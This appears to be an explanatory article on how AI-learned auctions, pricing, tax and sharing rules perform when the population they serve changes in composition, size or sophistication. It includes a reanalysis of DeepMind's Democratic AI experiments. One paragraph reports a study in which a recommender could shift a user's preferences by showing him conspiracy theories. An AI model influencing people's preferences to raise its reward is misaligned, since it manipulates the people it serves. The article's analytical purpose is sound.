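# Do AI-optimized rules for human groups stay good when the population changes?

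## How AI learns rules for groups of people

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that deals with choosing rules for people who pursue their own ends. Such rules include tax schedules, auctions, price lists, bonus schemes and quotas for sharing water. Game theory predicts what people will do under given rules. Mechanism design is often called "inverse game theory" (An and Du, 2026, *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*) because the designer starts from the result she wants and looks for rules under which self-interested people will produce it.

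For most of the field's history, designers found rules by proof. Computer scientists began to automate the search in the early 2000s, and since 2017 they have used neural networks to do it. They choose a goal, such as revenue or welfare, build a model of the people who will live under the rule, and let an algorithm adjust the rule to maximize the goal in that model. The result is a *learned rule*, and the modeled people are its *training population*. The people who later live under the rule may be richer or poorer than the training population, more numerous, or better at exploiting the rule.

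### Best response, equilibrium and strategyproofness

Suppose a woman wants to sell a used bicycle to one of three neighbors and does not know what it is worth to any of them. She asks for sealed bids and announces that the highest bidder gets the bicycle and pays what he bid. One neighbor, Ben, would pay up to $200. If he bids $200 and wins, he gains nothing, so he bids less, and how much less depends on the other two. If he expects the higher of their bids to be $150, he does best to bid $151 and gain $49. Economists call this his *best response*, the behavior that serves him best given the rule and what the others do.

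The three neighbors are in *equilibrium* when each plays a best response to the other two, so that nobody could gain by changing his bid alone. The textbook version of this auction assumes that each bidder's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between zero and some maximum, and that bidders care only about their average gain. In equilibrium, under the same auction rule, each bidder offers two-thirds of his value in a group of three and nine-tenths in a group of ten.

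Now suppose the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. Ben's bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays. Bidding below $200 can only make him miss the bicycle at a price he would have liked, and bidding above $200 can only make him win it at a price above what it is worth to him. So he bids $200, regardless of what his neighbors bid. A rule is *strategyproof* if no participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. *Regret* is the most a participant could gain by misreporting, so it measures how far a rule is from being strategyproof. If Ben bids truthfully against a rival bid of $150, his regret is about $50 in the first auction and zero in the second.

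The seller must also choose a *reserve price*, the lowest price at which she will sell. Suppose only one neighbor turns up, and his value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $200. A reserve of $r$ dollars then earns her $r(1 - r/200)$ on average, which is highest at $r = 100$, where she makes $50. On a poorer street, where values run from $0 to $80, she would never sell the bicycle with a reserve of $100, but a reserve of $40 would earn her $20 on average. The auction is strategyproof on both streets, but the reserve price that earns the most depends on who lives there.

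### Why designers use learning

In 1981, the economist Roger Myerson found the auction with the highest expected revenue for a single item. The problem is much harder with more items. Dütting, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning*, noted that 30 to 40 years of research had not fully resolved even the case of two bidders and two items. For two bidders and three items, with values rounded to five levels, a standard linear program took 69 hours, while their neural network, RegretNet, found an auction with lower regret in just over nine hours.

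Auction networks of this kind learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's parameters in the direction that raises revenue. For taxes and sharing rules, which unfold over time, designers mostly use *reinforcement learning*, a form of trial and error. A program takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and shifts toward actions that brought more reward. After many repetitions, it has a *policy*, a mapping from what it observes to what it does, with a high expected sum of future rewards. When the program designs the rules, its action might be to set a tax rate and its reward might be a measure of welfare.

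Both methods need a group for the rule to act on. Designers can't experiment on real people millions of times, so they use one of three substitutes.

### Values from an assumed distribution

In learned auctions the training population is a probability distribution. Dütting and colleagues assume that the auctioneer knows the distribution $F$ from which the bidders' values come, though not the values themselves. The computer draws a large sample of value profiles $v$ from $F$, feeds them to the network as if they were bids, and adjusts the network to maximize

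$$\mathbf{E}_{v \sim F}\Big[\sum_i p_i(v)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{regret}_i = 0 \text{ for every bidder } i,$$

where $p_i(v)$ is the payment of bidder $i$. To estimate regret, an inner search looks for each bidder's most profitable lie. Because training pushes the gain from lying toward zero, the designer can treat true values as bids and never has to compute an equilibrium. She assumes that bidders know their own values, want to maximize their gain, and will tell the truth once lying no longer pays.

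This is still the normal setup. *DiffAuction* (2026), an auction for places in AI-generated advertising images, assumes that the platform has access to the joint distribution of the advertisers' values. The platform learns the auction's weights offline and fixes them before anyone bids.

### Virtual players

A second substitute comes from recordings of real people. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which four people share a pool of resources. In each round, a planner hands out resources from the pool. Each player keeps some and returns the rest, and what they return grows before the next round. If they return too little, the pool runs out and the game ends.

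The researchers first recorded several hundred games under simple rules, which blended equal shares with shares proportional to what each player had last returned. They then trained neural networks on the recordings to imitate the players' choices as closely as possible. They used these *virtual players* to train a reinforcement-learning planner, whose reward was the total that the players took home. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) had earlier used about 4,000 recorded datasets in much the same way, but its planner maximized the votes of the virtual players.

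Here the designer sees what people chose, so she doesn't need a theory of why they chose it or an assumption that they are rational. This is an advantage in games where people reciprocate, sulk or give up. But she does assume that people will react to the new rule as the simulated players that imitate them do, although nobody in the recordings played under that rule.

### Agents that learn to serve themselves

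The third substitute uses no human data. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) built a small simulated economy in which artificial agents gather materials, trade them and build houses. Agents differ in skill, so the same labor earns some of them more than others. Each agent uses reinforcement learning to maximize its own utility, which rises with after-tax income (more slowly the richer the agent is) and falls with labor. A planner learns alongside them and sets the tax rate for each income bracket at the start of each simulated year. It can observe trades but not skills. Its reward is social welfare, defined in one version as the product of equality and productivity.

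Training the agents and the planner at the same time is unstable, because every change in the taxes changes which actions benefit the agents most. Zheng and colleagues therefore exposed the agents to highly random tax rates early in training, so that they had adapted to a wide range of taxes before the planner began to optimize. Unlike recordings, the agents can respond to taxes that no country has ever tried. However, Zheng and colleagues considered only rational agents that maximize their utility.

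### Where learned rules are in use

Advertising is the clearest case of commercial use. Websites that sell ad space through Google can let a machine-learning model set the reserve price, or floor, for each query in an otherwise conventional auction. According to Google's *Optimize floor prices in pricing rules (Beta)*, an undated help page, the model is optimized for long-term revenue and adjusts for bidders' long-term behavior, because buyers who face a low floor can lower their bids and still win.

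Whole auctions in the style of RegretNet went into use later. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic-Allocation and Anonymous Joint Advertising in E-commerce Platforms*, knew of no earlier nearly strategyproof auction of this kind that had gone live. They suspect the main obstacle was that the older networks output probabilities of winning, whereas a platform has to fill every slot with a definite ad. Their team, which includes researchers from the Chinese company Meituan, trained a network on logged bids to choose definite ads. In a month-long test on 40% of an e-commerce platform's traffic, it raised revenue by 1.87% over the previous auction, and the platform then adopted it fully. Platforms can also learn how to reward users. *Learning to Allocate Incentives for Incentivized Advertising via Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports live tests of a learned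 policy that decides how much to spend on rewarding users for engaging with ads.

Learned prices have been tested in real markets for longer. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes field experiments, begun in July 2018, in which reinforcement learning set the real prices of thousands of products on the Chinese marketplace Tmall. The developers had no simulator of the market, and learning from scratch on live customers would have lost money, so they first trained the system on logs of prices set by human specialists and older software. More recently, *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) describes a live pilot of several months in which an airline used data-driven prices for extras.

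The extent of such pricing is harder to establish. The OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025) describes a growing number of firms in travel, entertainment, retail and online platforms that let software set prices, but much of that software follows rules that people wrote. *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools* (Durbin and D'Innocenzio, Associated Press, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of more than 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries, in which 28% said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization". The article adds that the extent of its use among retailers is unclear, and quotes a retail technology specialist who calls price changes within the day exceedingly rare in groceries.

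Learned taxes and redistribution schemes are far from this stage. *TaxAgent* (2025) and *LLM Economist* (2025) use language models to set taxes, but only in simulated economies. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) tests a planner that shares out resources across a network, again only in simulation. The two studies with virtual players also tried their rules on paid volunteers, in groups of four. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues call Democratic AI a research method and explicitly not a recipe for using AI in public life. Zheng and colleagues warn against applying their results to any real economy.

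### What the training population fixes

Each of the three substitutes sets three characteristics of the group before the rule applies to anyone. The first is the group's *composition*, its mix of wealth, values, skills and habits. The second is the number of participants. The third is their *strategic sophistication*, which is how well they know the rule, work out a best response to it and carry out that response.

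| Training population | Composition | Number | Strategic sophistication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed distribution (Dütting and colleagues) | Whatever value distribution the auctioneer assumes | Set by the network, which has one input per bidder and item | Bidders would find the most profitable lie if there were one |
| Virtual players (Democratic AI) | Online workers in the UK and the US | Four | That of the recorded players |
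| Self-serving agents (Zheng and colleagues) | Skill levels that the simulation assigns | Four or ten | As close to optimal as training brings them |

Some of these limits are less strict than they seem. An and Du point out that newer auction networks, which use the transformer architecture familiar from language models, can take in varying numbers of bidders. That removes a technical obstacle, but a network that can accept an eleventh bidder may still run a poor auction for eleven. Training on logs from a live market makes the training population more like the real one, but the data still come from a particular time and place. Zhang and colleagues, for example, trained their auction on bids from one platform, where at most ten brands and ten stores compete for up to five slots.

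Zhang and colleagues' case also shows that a rule's performance can depend heavily on how sophisticated the participants are. They chose a nearly strategyproof auction over an exactly strategyproof one because it earned more. They argue that the remaining regret does little harm in practice because searching for the best misreport takes more effort than most advertisers will make. That is a sensible assumption about advertisers in 2025, but it would be less sensible if they had software to do the searching for them.

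Dütting and colleagues proved that an auction with high revenue and low regret in training will very probably have both with new bidders too, if the training sample is large enough and the new bidders' values come from the same distribution $F$. The theorem doesn't cover bidders from a different distribution, and the reserve price of $100 on the poorer street shows how much a designer can lose in that case even when no participant misbehaves. An and Du count this among the field's open problems, since nobody yet has a general method for ensuring that a learned auction's performance declines only gradually when the population of bidders shifts.

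## What it means for a rule to stay good

A seller offers an online course to a large group of people. A share $q$ of them value it at 10 dollars, and the rest value it at 4. Serving one more person costs the seller nothing, and people buy if the price is no higher than their value. A price of 10 then earns an average of $10q$ per person in the group, while a price of 4 earns 4 because everyone buys. An algorithm that tries out single prices on a training population with $q = 0.5$ will settle on 10, which earns 5 per person.

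Later, $q$ falls to 0.2. The frozen rule now earns 2 per buyer, while a price of 4 would earn 4. This rule has clearly gone bad. Other cases are less clear, because a rule can earn less than before and still be the best available, or earn as much as before when a much better one is available.

### The value of a rule in a population

Let $V(m, P)$ be the value of a rule $m$ in a population $P$, measured by the designer's own goal, such as revenue, welfare or votes. The population consists of a distribution of types $F$, a number of participants $n$ and a way of behaving $b$. A participant's type is whatever matters to the result apart from how well he plays the rule: his wealth, his values, his skill at his job. In symbols,

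$$V(m, P) = \mathbf{E}_{t \sim F^n}\big[\,g\big(m,\, t,\, b(m, t)\big)\big].$$

$V$ is the average score under the goal $g$, over many draws of $n$ types $t$ from $F$, when people of those types act under $m$ as $b$ describes. In the course example, $V$ is $10q$ for a single price of 10 and 4 for a single price of 4.

Economists who study robust auctions often use a simpler version of this definition. *Robustness in Mechanism Design* (Hartline, 2026) uses $M(F)$ for the expected performance of a mechanism $M$ when values come from $F$. This notation can leave out behavior when the auctions being compared give bidders no reason to misreport. Learned taxes and sharing rules don't guarantee this, so their definition needs to include behavior, $b$.

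People's behavior is a function of the rule. Someone who buys the course at a price of 4 but not at 10 behaves differently under the two rules, yet the population is the same under both. The population changes only if $F$, $n$ or the function $b$ changes.

### Four kinds of change

A claim that a rule is robust means little unless it specifies what change the rule is robust to. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) splits the interaction between a learning program and its environment into five parts that can change separately, such as what the program observes and how the world responds to its actions. The ranking of learning methods depended on which part changed, and no method was best in every case. For rules that govern groups, the changes to consider separately are changes in composition,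 in size and in sophistication, and changes that the rule itself causes.

Composition changes when $F$ does, as when $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2. An average can hide such a change. At $q = 0.5$ the mean value of the course is 7. The mean would also be 7 if everyone valued the course at 7, but then a price of 10 would sell nothing. *Ready from Day 1* (Wang, Perrault-Joncas and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a supply-chain system at Amazon. The participants are software policies that order stock for individual products, and a planner restrains them by announcing a cost for using delivery capacity. The total response to a given cost depends on the mix of products. When the researchers shifted the mix toward products with high or low demand, the error of a forecasting model given only population-level summaries rose from about 13% to above 20%. The error of a model also given a description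 of the mix stayed near 10% through moderate shifts. The policies stayed fixed, so the mix alone explains the difference, although the researchers made the shifts more extreme than they would expect in practice.

The number of buyers has no effect on the best price while the seller can serve everyone. Suppose instead that she has one place on the course and $q = 0.3$. A price of 4 always sells it. A price of 10 sells it if at least one of the $n$ buyers has the high value, so it earns

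$$10\,\big(1 - 0.7^n\big).$$

Suppose a seller has one item, and each buyer independently has a 30% chance of valuing it at 10 and otherwise values it at 4. With one buyer, a price of 10 earns 3 on average, while a price of 4 always sells, so the best price is 4. With two buyers, a price of 10 earns 5.1 on average, and with five it earns about 8.3. A seller who learned her price from buyers who came one at a time would give up more than half of her possible revenue when five came together, though nobody's tastes had changed.

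Sophistication belongs to $b$. Go back to unlimited places and $q = 0.5$, and let the seller charge 10 this week and 4 next week. If the high-value buyers are too impatient to hold out for a bargain, half of the buyers pay 10 and half pay 4, and she earns 7 per buyer. But a high-value buyer gains nothing by paying 10 and gains 6 by waiting. If a share $w$ of them wait, the seller earns

$$0.5\,\big[10(1-w) + 4w\big] + 0.5 \times 4 = 7 - 3w.$$

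Once more than two-thirds of them wait, this drops below the 5 that a fixed price of 10 would earn, and it falls to 4 when all of them wait.

*Intertemporal Price Discrimination with Time-Varying Valuations* (2020) distinguishes patient customers, who buy as soon as the price falls to their current value, from strategic ones, who also consider future prices. A strategic buyer of the course has to know that the price will fall, see that waiting is worthwhile, and remember to come back. Some buyers who don't wait may fail at one of these steps. Others may understand the scheme but want the course this week anyway, so their impatience is a preference and part of their type. The seller's sales figures look the same either way, but an app that alerts shoppers to coming price cuts would lead only the ill-informed buyers to wait. Wibowo and colleagues leave to future research the general problem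 of finding out from data alone which part has changed.

A rule can also cause any of these changes itself. Machine-learning researchers study this as performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of credit scoring, where customers alter their finances to suit the model. It uses $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the distribution that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$. By analogy, a rule that shapes its own population has the value $V(m, P(m))$. Economists have long known a related problem, called the Lucas critique, which is that behavior observed under one policy may not persist under another.

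Suppose that 100 people consider the course, that $q = 0.3$, and that the seller charges 10. Thirty people buy, she earns 300, and the other seventy stop visiting her site. For the thirty who remain, 10 is the best possible price, and retraining on their data would return the same price. A price of 4 would have kept all 100 and earned 400. *Performative Prediction* (2020) calls a model performatively stable if it is optimal for the distribution it brings about, so that retraining returns the same model. The price of 10 is stable in this sense, even though it earns less than a price of 4 would. Revenue per visitor rises from 3 to 10 because the seventy have left, so anyone who watched only that number would think the price had succeeded.

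Withdrawing a rule can help show whether it has changed people or they are only responding to it. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, introduced a fine at a group of day-care centers for parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, and their number did not fall after the fine ended. By the definition used here, the same parents were now a different population, even though the old rule was back. It is uncertain how far this result generalizes. Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, described similar situations to online survey participants, who expected to be late less often when there was a fine. The survey measured people's predictions about themselves, not the behavior of real parents, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on the original study alone.

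### Changes in the environment

A change in the world around the participants can also change which rule is best. If serving each person comes to cost the seller 5, then at $q = 0.3$ a price of 4 loses 1 per buyer and a price of 10 earns 1.5. The best price has changed even though the buyers are the same. Strictly, $V$ also depends on the environment, so a test of how a new population affects a rule should hold the environment fixed.

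*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021), a suite of test games for learning agents, makes this separation explicit. Its "substrate" is the physical part of a simulated world, such as the map, the objects and the laws of motion, and its "background population" is the other agents in that world. Each test puts unfamiliar agents in a familiar substrate. Economists sometimes divide things differently. *An Optimal Distributionally Robust Auction* (2020) lists robustness to "technology or preferences" separately from robustness to strategic behavior, which groups the environment with people's tastes. Real events often change both the environment and the people. A recession changes what things cost and lowers what people can pay, so a designer whose rule fails in a recession can't tell from the failure alone which change was responsible.

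### Four yardsticks

Let $P$ be the training population and $P'$ the new one. The most obvious measure of whether a rule $m$ stays good is $V(m, P')/V(m, P)$, its value in the new population divided by its value in the old one. This ratio is easy to compute, but it can fall either because the rule suits the new population less well or because the new population is harder to do well in under any rule. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of real data sets for testing machine-learning models on unfamiliar data, includes an example in which a model learns to find wheat heads in photographs of European fields and is then tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the new fields, the heads are harder to tell apart, and even a model trained there would score lower. Comparing the new score with the old one can't separate this effect from the effect of training on different fields.

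The remedy is to compare the frozen rule with the re-optimized rule $m^*$, the best that the same method would find for the new population. The loss is then

$$V(m^*, P') - V(m, P').$$

In *Simulated Human Learning in a Dynamic, Partially-Observed, Time-Series Environment* (2025), a teaching policy trained on easier simulated students did significantly worse with harder ones than a policy trained on those harder students. The first policy's drop in score alone would have shown little about whether it was still good, since harder students would presumably learn less from any teacher.

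This yardstick requires enough data from the new population to optimize a rule for it. *WILDS* did not have enough new data for any of its data sets to train a full-sized comparison model on the new distribution alone, so where possible it trained on a mixture of old and new. The measured loss also depends on which rules the method can find. At $q = 0.2$, a seller who can choose only a single price loses 2 per buyer by staying at 10. If she could also cut the price in the second week, and her buyers were impatient, the best rule would earn 5.2 and her loss would be 3.2. If rules shape their own populations, the designer must also decide whether $m^*$ should be best for the current population or for the one that would exist after the switch.

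An easier question is whether the learned rule still beats a simple one that needs no training, such as a flat tax, an equal split or a price that everybody accepts. If $s$ is the simple rule, the margin is $V(m, P') - V(s, P')$. If the margin is negative, the designer would have done better to use the simple rule. The largest possible margin depends on the setting. Hartline reviews a proof that a second-price auction for one item, with no reserve price, earns at least $1 - 1/n$ of the highest possible revenue if the $n$ bidders' values come independently from the same distribution and that distribution meets a mild condition called regularity. With ten such bidders, even a perfect learned auction can add only a tenth of the best possible revenue, and one that falls more than a tenth short of the best earns less than the simple auction.

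The table applies these three measures to the course, with a price of 4 as the simple rule. In the first two rows, the seller can set only a single price. In the last two rows, she can also cut the price in the second week, and $q$ stays at 0.5.

| Frozen rule and change | Value before and after | Value kept | Loss against the re-optimized rule | Margin over a price of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 10; $q$ falls from 0.5 to 0.2 | 5, then 2 | 40% | 2 | −2 |
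| Price of 10; $q$ falls from 0.8 to 0.5 | 8, then 5 | 63% | 0 | +1 |
| Price of 10; high-value buyers would no longer wait for a price cut | 5, then 5 | 100% | 2 | +1 |
| 10, then 4; all high-value buyers start to wait | 7, then 4 | 57% | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the seller earns much less than before, yet no other price would earn more. In the third row, by contrast, she earns as much as before but misses the 7 that a price cut would bring. She learned her fixed price from bargain hunters, on whom a price cut would have been wasted, but her buyers are now impatient. In the last row, the margin depends on which simple rule her scheme is compared with. It ties with a price of 4 and loses by 1 to a fixed price of 10.

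The remaining measure is who bears the loss, which requires a separate value for each group. When $q$ falls to 0.2 and the price stays at 10, the seller earns 2 less per buyer than she could have. Each high-value buyer pays 6 more than under the re-optimized price of 4. The low-value buyers go without the course but lose nothing by this measure, since at a price of 4 they would have paid exactly what it was worth to them. The largest loss per person therefore falls on the people who still buy, and the seller's accounts don't record it.

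Measures of a rule's performance also conflict when a designer wants a guarantee that covers many possible populations. Hartline considers one buyer whose value could lie anywhere between 1 and some maximum. If the maximum is 10, a price of 1 guarantees revenue of 1, the highest possible guarantee, but can earn 9 less than the best price would have. A suitable random price guarantees about 30% of the best price's revenue, whatever the buyer's value. Another random price keeps the largest shortfall to about 3.7, the smallest possible, but earns nothing from a buyer whose value is below about 3.7.

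Anunrojwong, Balseiro and Besbes (2024), in *The Best of Many Robustness Criteria in Decision Making*, measured how poorly a rule chosen by one criterion can perform on another. When the seller knew the mean and maximum of buyers' values, the pricing rule with the smallest worst-case shortfall could guarantee as little as 45% of the highest revenue that any rule could guarantee. They also found compromise rules that achieved at least 92% of the optimum on all three criteria at once. When the seller knew only the median and maximum, that figure fell to 61%.

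### Where the definition comes under strain

So far the goal has stayed fixed while the population changed. When people judge a rule by vote, the goal can change too, because new participants are also new voters. Suppose the buyers own the course jointly, and a rule replaces it with a longer, more expensive course that only the high-value members want. If members vote their interest, the rule wins 60% of the vote at $q = 0.6$ and 20% at $q = 0.2$, although nobody has changed their mind. $V$ now depends on the population in two ways, through the people who act under the rule and through the people who judge it. Comparing the rule's votes before and after the change therefore compares two different electorates. The loss against the re-optimized rule is still meaningful, because the same voters judge both rules. This applies to any planner that learned to win votes, as the one in Democratic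 AI did.

This difficulty doesn't arise when neural networks are trained to imitate a known voting rule that is slow to compute, because the known rule gives the right answer for any electorate. An and Du report that these networks' accuracy on new electorates depends critically on how far preferences and the number of voters differ from those in training. But when votes themselves are the goal, someone has to decide whether the founding members or the newcomers should judge, and measurement can't settle that.

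A rule that changes what people want raises the same problem within a single person. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially doesn't want to see them and scores the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later one at +100. If the designer adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, exposing him produces a higher total than leaving him alone whenever there are more than two rounds. If she instead judges every exposure by his original preferences, the system leaves him alone, but it would show conspiracy theories forever to a man who started out as a conspiracy theorist.

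Carroll and colleagues call such a situation normatively ambiguous, meaning that no policy is best by all the preferences the person could come to have. They compared eight ways of choosing whose preferences count, and each either rewarded influence that seems wrong or was so cautious that it led to inaction in many settings. The goal $g$ in $V(m, P)$ must therefore specify the time at which people's preferences are taken. A designer can at least compute a rule's value by people's earlier preferences and by their later ones, and treat a large gap between the two as a warning.

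A rule can also keep the same average payoff while one person loses most of their share. Suppose ten people each get 10 from a sharing rule, and after the population changes, nine get 11 and one gets 1, so the average is still 10. If the designer's goal is the average, the rule has kept all its value, and re-optimizing it might well produce the same result. If the tenth person gives up and leaves, the average rises to 11.

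*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) studied this process in prediction models, such as speech recognizers, that developers retrain on whoever still uses them. In one simulation, two groups started with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy. Chance made one group slightly smaller, retraining then favored the larger one, and more of the smaller group left. After 500 rounds it had almost disappeared. *Causal Modeling for Fairness in Dynamical Systems* (2019) points out that overall accuracy can improve while this happens, because the badly served group makes up a shrinking share of users. Hashimoto and colleagues therefore judge a model by its worst result for any group in any round, citing John Rawls's principle that a fair arrangement makes the worst-off group as well off as possible.

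A model can do much worse for one group than it does on average. On one *WILDS* data set of online comments, a standard model was right 92% of the time overall but only 56% of the time for the group it served worst. But a low score for one group doesn't prove that a change in the population caused it. *WILDS* also examined records of pedestrians whom New York police had stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon, and tried to predict which of them had one. Accuracy differed widely by race and location, and training separate models for the worst-served groups did not narrow the gaps. The likelier cause was noisier data for those groups, perhaps because of biased policing. So a group's loss from a frozen rule, like the designer's loss, has to be measured against what a re-optimized rule would have given that group.

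## Tests of learned rules on new groups of people

A direct way to test a learned rule is to stop training it and have new people play under it for money. Researchers at Google DeepMind have done this with rules for sharing an investment, managing a common pool and recommending connections in a network. They had trained each rule on simulated players, so the experiments tested whether it also worked with real people. Because the new participants came from the same kinds of online platforms as the people the simulations were modeled on, the experiments tested a change of individuals much more than a change of population.

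### A vote on sharing an investment

The investment game in Democratic AI has four players. In every round, one of them, the head player, receives 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, all receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins, which stays fixed throughout the game. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund is multiplied by 1.6, and a rule divides it among the four. If the rule divides it equally, each coin put in returns 0.4 coins to every player, so the group gains 0.6 coins but the player who put it in loses 0.6.

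In the published version of the study, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, set the learned rule against three standard ones. The strict egalitarian rule gives everyone an equal share. The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what he put in. The liberal egalitarian rule looks at the fraction of his coins that each player contributed. If player $i$ has $e_i$ coins and contributes $c_i$, and the four together contribute $C$, he receives

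$$y_i = 1.6\,C \cdot \frac{c_i/e_i}{\sum_j c_j/e_j}.$$

If three tail players have 2 coins each and contribute both, and the head player contributes 5 of his 10, the fund holds 11 coins and grows to 17.6. Under the strict egalitarian rule, everyone gets 4.4. Under the libertarian rule, the head player gets 8 and each tail player gets 3.2. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player gets about 2.5 and each tail player about 5, so the head player loses about half of what he put in.

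People responded to these incentives in a first experiment with 756 players. Contributions fell over the rounds under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the tail players soon learned to contribute, but the head player's contributions stayed flat and were lower when the tail players were poorer. A popular rule therefore has to favor the tail players, who have three of the four votes, without discouraging the head player, who has most of the money, from contributing.

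The virtual players for this game learned from recorded pilot games to predict how many coins a player would contribute next, given everyone's coins, contributions and payouts. They also had to vote. In the pilot games, people's votes depended most on what they had received relative to their own coins, so the researchers had a virtual player choose rule A over rule B with probability

$$p(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-1.4\,(a-b)}},$$

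where $a$ and $b$ are his total payouts under the two rules, each divided by his coins per round.

The researchers then ran a tournament in which virtual players voted on the three standard rules and many mixtures of them. The liberal egalitarian rule won, and the researchers used it as the opponent in training. A second network learned to divide the fund to win as many votes as possible against that rule. This network receives only the coins and contributions of the current round and has no memory of earlier ones. The researchers froze it after 10,000 updates. They went through the whole cycle more than once, and the recordings included games under earlier versions of the learned rule, so the virtual players were based partly on how people react to rules of this kind.

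The frozen rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one but is harsher on free riders. It returns almost nothing to a player who contributes less than about half of his coins.

For the main test, the researchers recruited 2,508 new participants. Each group played ten practice rounds with equal shares, then ten rounds under the learned rule and ten under a standard rule, in an order that varied between groups. Players had to work out the rules from their payouts, without being told them. They then voted for the rule they wanted in a short bonus game. The chance that a rule would be used in that game equaled its share of the four votes, so no player could gain by voting against their own preference. The learned rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule.

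### How the vote varied with starting wealth

The averages cover five degrees of inequality. The table gives the learned rule's percentage of the vote at each, calculated from the counts in the supplement to Koster and colleagues' preprint. The last column gives the rule's predicted percentage against its strongest rival, based on the virtual players.

| Coins per tail player (head player: 10) | Against strict egalitarian | Against libertarian | Against liberal egalitarian | Against liberal egalitarian, as predicted |
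|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56.8 | 62.1 | 43.5 | 51.3 |
| 4 | 70.3 | 66.7 | 51.8 | 51.0 |
| 6 | 62.8 | 58.3 | 58.2 | 51.6 |
| 8 | 68.8 | 57.5 | 51.1 | 51.5 |
| 10 | 70.7 | 59.9 | 64.5 | 51.9 |

Against the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned rule won 64.5% of the vote when everyone had equal wealth. The published article combines the two most unequal conditions, in which the learned rule won 47.4% of the vote, and reports no reliable difference between the rules. The vote was nearly tied when tail players had 4 coins, but the learned rule won only 162 of 372 votes when they had 2. If those 372 votes were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about once in 80 experiments. The evidence is weaker than that because members of a group vote on the same games. However, the published test was one-sided and could only detect a win for the learned rule, so it doesn't rule out a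 loss in the most unequal groups.

The methods don't support a gap in the training data as the explanation for the learned rule's poor result when tail players had 2 coins. The network that divides the fund trained on simulated games in which tail players had 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10 coins, which covers every condition in the test. The human recordings were less complete. Of 4,809 recorded blocks of play, 966 had equal wealth, 326 had tail players with 4 coins and 322 had tail players with 2. Most of the others had uneven mixtures such as 10, 5, 4 and 3, or random amounts. The recordings did not include the conditions with three tail players at 6 coins or at 8, so the virtual players had to generalize to them. Yet the learned rule did well at 6 coins, and it did badly at 2 even though the recordings included that condition.

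A more likely reason is that there was little room to improve on the simple rules there. In the researchers' simulations, the liberal egalitarian rule was already the best choice when tail players had 2 coins. A learned rule that matches the best simple rule has lost nothing compared with a re-optimized rule, even though it no longer wins votes.

Votes in the simulation varied much less with wealth than real votes did. The simulation predicted that the learned rule would narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule, with 51% or 52% of the vote, at every level of inequality, whereas the real results ran from 43.5% to 64.5%. Across all fifteen comparisons with standard rules, it predicted the right winner fourteen times and missed the vote share by about five percentage points on average. Some of this error is sampling noise, since most conditions had only about 150 voters, but some probably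 comes from the voting formula, which counts only payouts relative to a player's own coins. Among real voters, the absolute size of the payout also predicted votes against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules. A designer who relied on the simulation would have chosen a popular rule but expected it to be equally popular in rich and poor groups.

### Imitated people or self-interested learners

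Recording thousands of games is expensive, and a designer could avoid it if training on simulated players that simply pursue their own earnings produced an equally good rule. Koster and colleagues tested this by training a second rule in the same way, but on what they called rational players. Each rational player starts with a randomly chosen level of generosity. After every round, it uses the exact rule to calculate which change in its contribution would have raised its own earnings, assuming the others keep theirs the same, and shifts its contribution in that direction. The rational players voted by the same formula as the virtual players, so the two training populations differed only in how they played.

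Another 736 participants tried both rules, and 57.2% preferred the one trained on imitated humans. Its lead was largest under moderate inequality, with 66.7% of the vote when tail players had 6 coins and 64.5% when they had 8. When wealth was equal, it won 47.9%, effectively a tie.

In unequal groups, the rule trained on rational players paid the three tail players and neglected the head player. Real head players quickly stopped contributing under this rule, even though it favored three of the four voters. When tail players have 2 coins each, the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins, so little is left to share without that player's contribution. Groups earned less in total than under the rule trained on imitated humans, and both the head player and the tail players were worse off.

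The simulation of selfish players probably failed to predict a selfish reaction because its players learned too slowly. The researchers chose learning rates that let the rational players settle down near the end of the ten rounds. A head player who adjusts that slowly keeps paying into the fund for several rounds after it has stopped paying him back, and a rule can exploit this delay. Real head players gave up sooner. If this is right, the experiment exposes a fault in one model of self-interested learning and is weaker evidence for the paper's broader conclusion that human data may be crucial.

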